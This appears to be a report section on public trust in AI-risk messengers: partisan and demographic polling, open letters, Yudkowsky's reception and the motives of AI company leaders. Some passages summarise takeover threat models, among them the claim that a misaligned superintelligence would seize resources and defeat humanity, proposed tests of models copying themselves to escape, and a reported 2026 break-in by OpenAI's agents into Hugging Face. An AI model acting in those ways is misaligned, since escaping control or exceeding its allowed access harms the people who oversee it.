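Trust in governments varies more visibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys in more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters in the United States lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A minister might therefore be a better person to present a safety rule in some countries than in others, though these questions measure trust in governments' ability to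 regulate, not whether people believe their warnings.

### Party

Democrats and Republicans are about equally worried about AI, according to *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 U.S. adults, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The parties differed more over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

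Two 2026 polls show where partisan differences are larger. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July poll of 1,320 adults, covered whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, covered the president's AI policy and whether safety or innovation should come first. The table lists their results alongside those of the other polls.

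| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| Distrust developers to give safety enough priority | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 78% | 58% |
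| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 86% | 18% |

The samples and dates differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But the partisan gap is 10 points or less on the danger and on safety as a goal, around 20 on companies and government, and 68 when the question names the president. This suggests that associating a safety proposal with a prominent politician could make it more partisan than its content alone would.

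Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in a survey of 1–5 October that slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans to handle AI, while many were unsure or trusted neither party. The companies' images may also be changing. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that the reputations of the AI firms it tracks had shifted to the right, except for Anthropic's.

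*Public perception of scientists* reports that American conservatives view scientific research favourably but the scientific community unfavourably. This is a problem for academics who warn about AI, but a limited one, because Eom and colleagues found that trust in science hardly predicts worry about AI. The study grouped respondents by how much authority they gave science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Of those who gave it little authority, 53% thought AI was very or extremely risky, compared with 44% of the middle group and 48% of those who gave it the most.

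### Age and sex

Young adults were the most worried in several recent surveys. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg found in summer 2026 that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of the oldest group.

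The Fox News poll, taken before the 2026 midterm elections, found that older voters were more likely than voters under 30 to say that AI use was moving too fast. The question was different, and young people's opinions have also changed. Gallup (2026) reports that young adults became more sceptical in 2026 about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it. A campaign that assumed young people were relaxed about AI because they use it most would now be out of date.

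Women are somewhat more worried than men. Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI very or extremely risky for society. In the Bryson Gillette survey, men made up 64% of those who wanted companies to keep developing expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

### Religion and religious leaders

Religious leaders have standing to speak about AI even without technical knowledge, because many people look to them on questions of human dignity and work. Pope Francis addressed the leaders of the G7 countries on AI in 2024. His successor, Leo XIV, said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution. He was alluding to Leo XIII, who defended workers during the first one.

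There is little direct evidence of how much the public trusts religious leaders on AI. No religious leader appears among the trusted sources that Bryson Gillette's summary highlights. Walter and colleagues found that people who followed more Christian media had slightly more favourable views of AI science in 2024, but the association had disappeared by 2025. In the 68-country study, more religious people trusted scientists slightly more on average, so there is no general reason to expect religious audiences to reject a scientist's warning.

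The best evidence on a pope as a speaker comes from research on climate change. In 2015, Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical calling for climate action. In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) compared national surveys of Americans from before and after its publication. They found no general rise in concern about the climate. Conservatives who had heard of the encyclical were less concerned than those who had not, and conservative Catholics who disagreed with the encyclical tended to lower their opinion of the pope's credibility on the climate.

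A survey experiment by Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2017), *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*, gave a more encouraging result. Americans who saw a photograph of Francis before answering questions were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the before-and-after surveys, but it measured people's judgements only minutes after they saw the photograph. A pope might find it easier to persuade people about AI than about climate change, because fewer of them already hold a partisan position that conflicts with his.

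### Whether listeners need a speaker like themselves

In an Edelman poll covered by Fortune (2025), people were on average twice as likely to trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI as they were to trust a chief executive or government leader. This is weak evidence for the common advice to match the speaker to the audience. Chief executives and politicians are not widely trusted, and the phrase "someone like me" encourages each respondent to imagine an agreeable person. The article was also mainly about employers persuading their staff to use AI. Colleagues have relevant experience of using AI at work, but it does not make them better judges of whether AI could escape human control.

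Public opinion does not fit a strong version of the claim that people are persuaded by speakers like themselves. Most of the best-known people warning about AI are men, and few are prominent Republicans, yet women worry more than men and Republicans worry as much as Democrats. In the 2026 focus groups run by Engagious, the same sequence of arguments worked with men and women of both ideologies. Women or Republicans might worry even more if they heard from more people like themselves, but only an experiment could settle that.

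Experiments on party cues, which tell people where their party or its leader stands, show that group membership can strongly influence which policies people support. In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) asked liberal and conservative students about a generous or a strict welfare programme. Once students learned which party supported the programme, they mostly followed their own party and paid little attention to the content, but they denied that the party's position had influenced them.

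Welfare was already a partisan subject, and Cohen's students heard from only one side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues. They told some Americans that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position often changed opinions more than the arguments did, but the arguments persuaded people about equally well whether or not they knew their leader disagreed.

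If this carries over to AI, arguments for a proposal can have some effect on Republicans even if no Republican presents them. The proposal's supporters have more reason to worry about a party leader opposing it, which could cancel much of the gain. That risk is probably greater for a specific measure, such as a pause, than for general concern about AI. Landymore reports that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development.

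### Trusting a speaker and changing one's mind

An ordinary trust poll gives respondents no message, so it cannot measure how much the speaker affects persuasion. Such a poll can find that the public trusts university researchers far more than executives even if both would persuade equally well. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI and the environment, a scientist and a news outlet changed beliefs by almost the same amount.

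People may also trust researchers because they already agree with them, so those who trust researchers may support regulation even if no researcher persuaded them. Similarly, Walter and colleagues found that people who considered AI scientists more credible were more likely to support federal funding for AI research, but enthusiasm for AI could have caused both answers. The five factors and ideology together accounted for only 20% of the variation in support for funding AI research, compared with 46% for science in general.

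People also cannot reliably report who influences them, as Cohen's students showed. A respondent may sincerely say that she trusts independent experts even though she took her opinion from a celebrity, a friend or her party.

The most popular measures leave little room for any speaker to add support. Since 86% of Americans already favour independent safety standards, a speaker could raise that figure by at most 14 points. Speakers have much more room to raise AI's importance to voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction included it. For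 most of the others, a trusted speaker would need to give them a reason to put AI ahead of the cost of living, rather than prove the danger again.

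## How credentials, prizes and lists of signatories affect belief

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly exaggerated, so a voter cannot use the prize alone to decide which view to believe.

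The prize is still some evidence, because a non-specialist who cannot follow a scientist's work can rely on the judgement of a committee that could. But the committee judged only the work, and a warning about AI usually contains several claims that require different knowledge. Hinton's research is directly relevant to how networks learn, less relevant to how fast AI will improve, and almost irrelevant to whether governments could enforce a pause.

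Voters can't tell from the title "professor of computer science" whether someone has studied the arguments about AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. The paper suggests that unfamiliarity lowers concern, but low concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

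Skill at building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. The same paper cites a survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, while a tenth answered 2026. In the next edition of that survey, the median date was more than a decade earlier.

A long list of signatories reduces the risk of trusting a single prizewinner who is an eccentric. Campaigners have relied on such lists for three well-known statements about AI.

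### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories and named two in its headline, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also signed. The institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures.

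The list soon included false signatures in the names of OpenAI's Sam Altman, LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Vice reported that the institute stopped displaying new names while it checked them. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* then reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had objected to it. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper on language models comes first in the letter's references, agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking. But in a reply covered in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they complained of "fearmongering" about imagined digital minds.

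The signatories did not all agree with the letter either. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of them for an article in Communications of the ACM. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. All of them thought that companies were releasing advanced systems dangerously fast. Some signed to push regulators to act, and others to give developers an excuse to slow down. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of unease at the pace of AI than of belief in the letter's warning about existential risk.

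In April 2023, YouGov ran a small experiment on whether mentioning the signatories won support for a six-month pause. It randomly gave each of 1,000 American adults one of three versions of a question about the pause.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, citing "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
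| The same, plus critics who think the letter overstates the risks | 60% | 20% |

About 330 people saw each version, so chance could easily produce a four-point gap. The results are consistent with anything from a slight loss of support to a gain of about 11 points. The second version gave the leaders' reason as well as their number, so even a clear gain might have come from the reason. YouGov had used exactly the same wording in a larger poll a few days earlier and found 69% support, so ordinary differences between polls changed the result by more than the four-point gap between versions.

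### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

The extinction statement's signatories had more relevant credentials than those of the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, who had just left Google, along with Bengio and the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. It also names the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and mentions professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The organisers confirmed each signature by email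 or personal contact, which avoided the fake signatures that had appeared on the pause letter. They also noted that no leader of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed.

Some journalists emphasised executives and companies rather than the scientists whose standing the organisers had stressed. The press release was headed "Top AI Scientists Warn", but the German broadcaster DW titled its report *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Meyer (2023) named one executive in the headline *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, and Popular Science published *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. These headlines presented the statement to readers as a message from business, which invites suspicion.

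In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie E and Moss (2023) estimated from a poll taken days after the statement's release that 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. They did not compare people who knew who had signed the statement with people who did not, so the poll cannot show how much the signatories' names affected agreement.

Concern about AI did not visibly rise after the statement. Jamie E and Moss estimated that 68% of adults worried about AI at most a little in their daily lives, compared with 71% in April. When YouGov asked about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 46% were very or somewhat concerned in April (YouGov, 2023) and 43% in November (YouGov, 2023). The statement is therefore unlikely to have had a large and lasting effect on the public, though concern might have fallen further without it.

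The Center for AI Safety may have aimed its *Statement on AI Risk* at other experts as much as at the public. The Center says in the statement that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but is less likely to do so when Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. Politicians noticed the statement too. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government was looking at the issue very carefully, and he hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. But he had already met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement came out, so he might have acted anyway.

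### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

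Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed again, but many of the other signatories had no technical credentials. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope on AI, the actor Stephen Fry, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

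Bannon's followers may take his signature as a sign that they can want a ban without joining the other side, and Democrats may take Rice's the same way. Bannon's signature is not evidence about whether engineers can control superintelligence. Experiments on party cues make it plausible that such signatures can keep a proposal from becoming partisan, but nobody has tested this effect on this statement.

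Fame affected coverage of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Government published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), naming the prince first, and AFP published *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The number later grew to 71,390 on the statement's page and to 134,015 in the institute's list of its letters. Anyone could sign, so these totals measure how many supporters the campaign reached but not how many people it persuaded.

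The institute released a poll on the same day, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Respondents answered before the statement appeared, so the poll shows that many people already agreed with it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5% who supported unregulated development, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

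Employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They wanted governments to help prepare ways to slow AI development, including tools built with international coordination (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the wording because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the risks. Such wording helps to collect signatures, but readers learn less from each one about what the signer believes.

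### The gateway belief model

Research on climate change offers a theory of why lists of signatories might work. In the gateway belief model, learning how many scientists agree strengthens a person's own belief that the problem is real and serious, which then increases their support for action.

Telling people that scientists agree raises their estimate of that agreement much more than it raises their own belief in the science. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about consensus raised perceived agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, about 71% of people who saw the message would give a higher estimate of scientific agreement than the average person who did not. For belief in the facts, the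 figure would be about 55%, where 50% means no effect. The effect on support for public action is even less certain, and a climate experiment in 27 countries found no direct effect.

When people hear how many scientists agree on a claim, they also learn something about the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans what they would believe about climate change if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing it. In the control group of 847, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Respondents guessed on average that 78% of climate scientists agreed, so at that rate, learning the true figure of 97% would raise their belief by four or five points.

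Higher agreement made the scientists seem more skilled, which explained a good part of the effect on belief in two of three samples but very little in the third. It also made them seem more biased, which is a reasonable inference because a field can reach near-unanimity by driving out dissenters as well as by finding the truth. For about a quarter of respondents, belief in human-caused climate change fell as agreement rose. A short paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by about two more points, perhaps because it made skill a better explanation for the scientists' agreement.

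Dan Kahan, who studies science communication at Yale, questions whether these effects hold outside the laboratory. He points out that people in ordinary life hear competing messages and interpret them in ways that protect their group identity. The reception of the pause letter fits his objection, since critics replied within days of the signatures.

There is direct evidence that the model applies to AI, but it concerns AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Messages about scientific consensus raised perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Hope mattered more among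 people who thought scientists worked together effectively, while favourable beliefs mattered more among those who doubted it.

The experiments give some reason to think that perceived agreement matters for AI as it does for climate change, but they don't prove that a consensus about danger would frighten people into supporting regulation. To increase that support, a warning would have to make people worry, and hope about AI might even make them less willing to restrict it. Walter and colleagues also found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, so AI scientists would start from a worse position when giving such a warning.

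A campaigner could not honestly claim a 97% consensus on extinction. Jamie E and Moss cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance at around 5–10%. Researchers agree more widely on less dramatic points. In the 2023 edition of the survey that gave the 2061 forecast, about 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

### When listeners learn that experts disagree

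In July 2023, another group of technology experts played down the threat from what Fortune (2023) called "evil robot overlords", but still wanted a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation. Experts can therefore disagree sharply about the risk of extinction but much less about what to do. Someone who sees only the headlines is likely to think they disagree about everything.

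The polls suggest that open disagreement reduces support only slightly. Mentioning the critics in the question changed YouGov's result from 61% to 60%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question that month, which said that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not. It estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. That support is ten points below YouGov's 61%, but the survey used different people and 20% gave a neutral answer, so the mention of dissenters may not explain the gap.

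Belief in the danger may be easier to weaken than support for a precaution. When Orchinik and colleagues asked about an evenly split field, people believed less in human-caused climate change and thought the scientists less skilled, but also less biased. Opponents can exploit this by making a field look more divided than it is. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which brief climate misinformation lowered perceived scientific consensus, which tended to lower belief and support for action.

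If a third of the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it might collapse, most people would want it closed for checks without first deciding who was right. The same reasoning supports testing and safety standards for AI, which would do relatively little harm if the worried experts are wrong. It is a weaker argument for a long ban, which would delay whatever good AI might do.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky

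Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree and did not attend high school. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he has argued for more than two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. His reception shows how people respond to a prominent speaker with almost none of the usual credentials.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter. According to thezvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, he thought the letter was a step in the right direction but a six-month pause was far too short. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called instead for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which countries should enforce even by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. In place of a degree, *Time* cited his reputation, describing him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". The next day,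 a Fox News reporter at the White House introduced him as an expert from MIRI and asked whether everyone on Earth would die. The affiliation was enough to get his claim raised in the briefing room, but people there laughed and it got no serious answer.

Much of the criticism of the essay was about the airstrikes, which some readers took as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, as they might with nuclear weapons. A reader can reject that policy and still agree with him about the danger.

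In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training can give an AI system aims that nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food but produced people who also enjoy artificial sweeteners with little or no energy. In their view, a superintelligence with such aims would use the world's resources for them and win any conflict with humanity. Everyone would die, so engineers could not learn from the mistake and try again. They want an international treaty to monitor even fairly small clusters of advanced chips.

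Endorsements from the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the security expert Bruce Schneier, among others, lent the book credibility. Schneier said he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction, so he was recommending the book as worth reading, not endorsing its conclusion.

Several reviewers dealt mainly with the argument. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can inspect and correct an AI system as they train it, and that imperfect aims need not lead a system to seize power. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the case depended on a sudden leap in ability that the authors barely defended. Max Harms of MIRI replied that it does not, because however gradual the progress, there must be a first time that an AI system can overpower humanity, and nobody can test beforehand how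 it will behave then. This is a good reply to Collier, but it leaves open MacAskill's point about how much developers could learn from slightly weaker systems.

Other reviewers discussed both the argument and the people making it. Adam Becker disputed the idea of superintelligence in *The Atlantic*, in a review whose title called those who spread warnings about it useful idiots. Sigal Samuel, in *Vox*, treated the authors' certainty as the product of a worldview and compared that worldview with a rival one in which AI is a normal technology. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, was mostly irritated by their manner and likened their digressions to being shut in a room with annoying students. These reviewers made little of the missing degree. Those who wanted to discount the authors said more about their subculture, confidence and prose.

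Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is weak evidence against him. No university taught AI safety when he began, and he was writing about the danger long before Hinton or Bengio did so publicly. Their later agreement that the risk is serious suggests he had identified a real problem, although neither shares his near-certainty. His research record is more relevant and more mixed. MIRI conceded in 2020 that its main line of technical work had largely failed. Critics can take that as a reason to doubt his judgement, while he can cite it as evidence that the problem is as hard as he says.

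No one knows how much Yudkowsky's background reduces his credibility with ordinary readers. The book became a bestseller, but people who buy a book with that title are not typical readers. Kestin and Soares found that estimates of the risk rose slightly at the Harvard talk they studied, but they had no comparison group. No one seems to have run an experiment that gives readers the book's central argument under Yudkowsky's name, Hinton's name or no name.

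## How suspected motives affect belief when company leaders warn

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, know more about the newest AI systems than almost any outside critic. Both have warned that such systems could do catastrophic harm. But their companies sell those systems, so a listener who cannot check the warnings may wonder what the two men gain by giving them.

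### Experiments on speakers with something to gain

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read a newspaper interview with either a career criminal or a respected public official, who argued that the authorities should have either more power over criminals or less. When the criminal argued for less, students' opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the official.

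The criminal would lose if readers agreed with him, which gave them a reason to think he meant it. They may also have believed him partly because they assumed a criminal knows what criminals fear. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, attributes the result to integrity and adds that people seem more trustworthy when they have nothing to gain. The claim about having nothing to gain goes a little beyond the experiment, which compared a man who stood to lose with one who stood to gain.

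Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished two reasons to distrust a speaker: his background may have distorted his view of the facts (knowledge bias), or he may be unwilling to report what he knows (reporting bias). Students at the University of Massachusetts were given a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The experimenters varied whether his background was in business or environmentalism, to raise suspicion of knowledge bias, and whether he was addressing the company's supporters or environmentalists, to raise suspicion of reporting bias. The speech was more persuasive when he had a business background or a pro-business audience, because students could not then attribute it to his own leanings or a wish to please his listeners. Students also thought him less sincere when he seemed to be telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear.

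Later work on political rumours supports this. Berinsky (2017) found that the most effective denial of the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" came from a Republican, who had a partisan reason to let the rumour spread.

Listeners can also correct for a speaker's bias instead of ignoring the speaker. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) ran five experiments in which people valued imaginary used cars based on estimates from sources who differed in mechanical skill and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. More skilled sources had a larger effect, and the answers fitted a model in which people adjust a biased estimate and then weigh it by the source's skill. Suppose a seller's friend values a car at $10,000, and the listener thinks such friends add about $1,000. The listener would treat the estimate as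 $9,000 and give that figure more weight if the friend were a mechanic.

By the same logic, someone who thinks AI executives exaggerate should scale their warnings down but would still learn something from them. But this correction works only if the listener knows the direction of the bias. A seller's friend plainly wants a high price, while people disagree about whether a chief executive gains or loses by calling AI dangerous.

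### Admission or advertisement

Most companies insist that their products are safe. Tobacco companies did so for decades after their own researchers had linked smoking to cancer. A chief executive who says that his product might kill people risks regulation, lawsuits and lost customers, so his warning, like the criminal's plea for tougher courts, appears to go against his own interests.

The best evidence for this reading is that some of the warnings came before the speakers had AI companies of their own to promote. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the familiar charge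 that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and thinks he feels a genuine obligation to describe what he expects.

Critics who allege hype reply that warning about a product's dangers also makes it seem impressive. An investor who hears that a company's software might one day overpower humanity may conclude that it is capable enough to replace an accountant. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Most people in September's Politico poll did not take so strong a view.

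The accusation that company leaders hype AI can be partly tested, because they also forecast how fast it will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. AI experts underestimated the pace, and the public and the "superforecasters" with the best records on geopolitics underestimated it by more. Todd had a stake in the result because he was accused in 2025 of repeating executives' hype, although he found that his own forecasts had been too slow as well. His findings are a reason to discount the leaders' dates somewhat, but not to dismiss them. The leaders' record on dates is little help in judging whether powerful AI would escape control.

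Critics also accuse established companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they want rules because rules hurt competitors more. For example, a law requiring audits that cost $20 million a year would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but would take half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Hassabis publicly disagreed. Two years later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the company had supported exempting smaller developers from California's AI safety law. That is a good answer about start-ups, but Anthropic could still want to burden rivals of its own size.

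The critics have interests too. Meta was giving away its models and stood to lose from licensing, and Sacks came from venture capital, which funds start-ups. Listeners who apply the critics' standard for Altman and Amodei should discount the accusations as well.

Leaders would also behave differently depending on whether they wanted hype or regulatory capture. A leader who only wants publicity would describe the danger vividly but resist binding rules, while one seeking capture would ask for rules that their company already meets. A sincere leader would accept some rules that hurt their company. Listeners can therefore learn more from the details of a proposal than from the warning that comes with it, but few people read the details.

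Elon Musk's record shows how hard it is to separate the motives. When he began warning about AI in 2014, he had no AI company. In March 2023, he signed the pause letter and incorporated xAI, a rival to OpenAI. In September 2026, he dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction as a "psy op", then endorsed Amodei's call to slow down a few days later. Listeners can cite his 2014 warnings as evidence of sincerity or his actions in 2023 as evidence of self-interest, depending on how they already see him.

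### Altman asks Congress for regulation

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee that if AI "goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above some level of capability and could withdraw the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and outside experts would audit compliance.

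Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Durbin, who is not a specialist, saw the plea as going against the companies' interests, and his surprise resembles that of readers who encountered a criminal asking for tougher courts. When Senator John Kennedy asked about money, Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. His answer addressed the most obvious motive, but a chief executive without shares still gains power and reputation when his company succeeds. In December 2024, Altman acknowledged that he had held a small indirect stake through an investment fund.

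Critics focused on the licence. OpenAI was then the leading developer and had the money and lawyers to satisfy an agency, while a newcomer would need permission to catch up. Altman had anticipated the objection and asked senators to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency, so large companies did not all want one.

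OpenAI's later conduct gives more reason for doubt than the testimony. A month after it, *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, partly so that general-purpose systems like its own would not automatically count as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI systems would be "disastrous".

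There are innocent explanations. A company may prefer one federal law to many state laws, and Altman may have changed his mind as competition with China intensified. However, a company risks almost nothing by asking for regulation in general terms before a legislature drafts a law, and Congress was nowhere near passing one in 2023. The senators had good reason to believe that AI could be dangerous, but Altman's request was weak evidence that OpenAI would accept restraint.

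### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic would use the time to protect the models against theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what people intend, and would wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

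Amodei presented the delay as a real sacrifice. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 additional staff, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Amodei had claimed a similar sacrifice in March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* event that the company had held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months over safety.

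The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its model probably understates the effect slightly. The effect is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and much of that work will carry over to the new one.

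Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland thinks this could matter more. If the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because these figures come from the same model, their agreement is weak confirmation.

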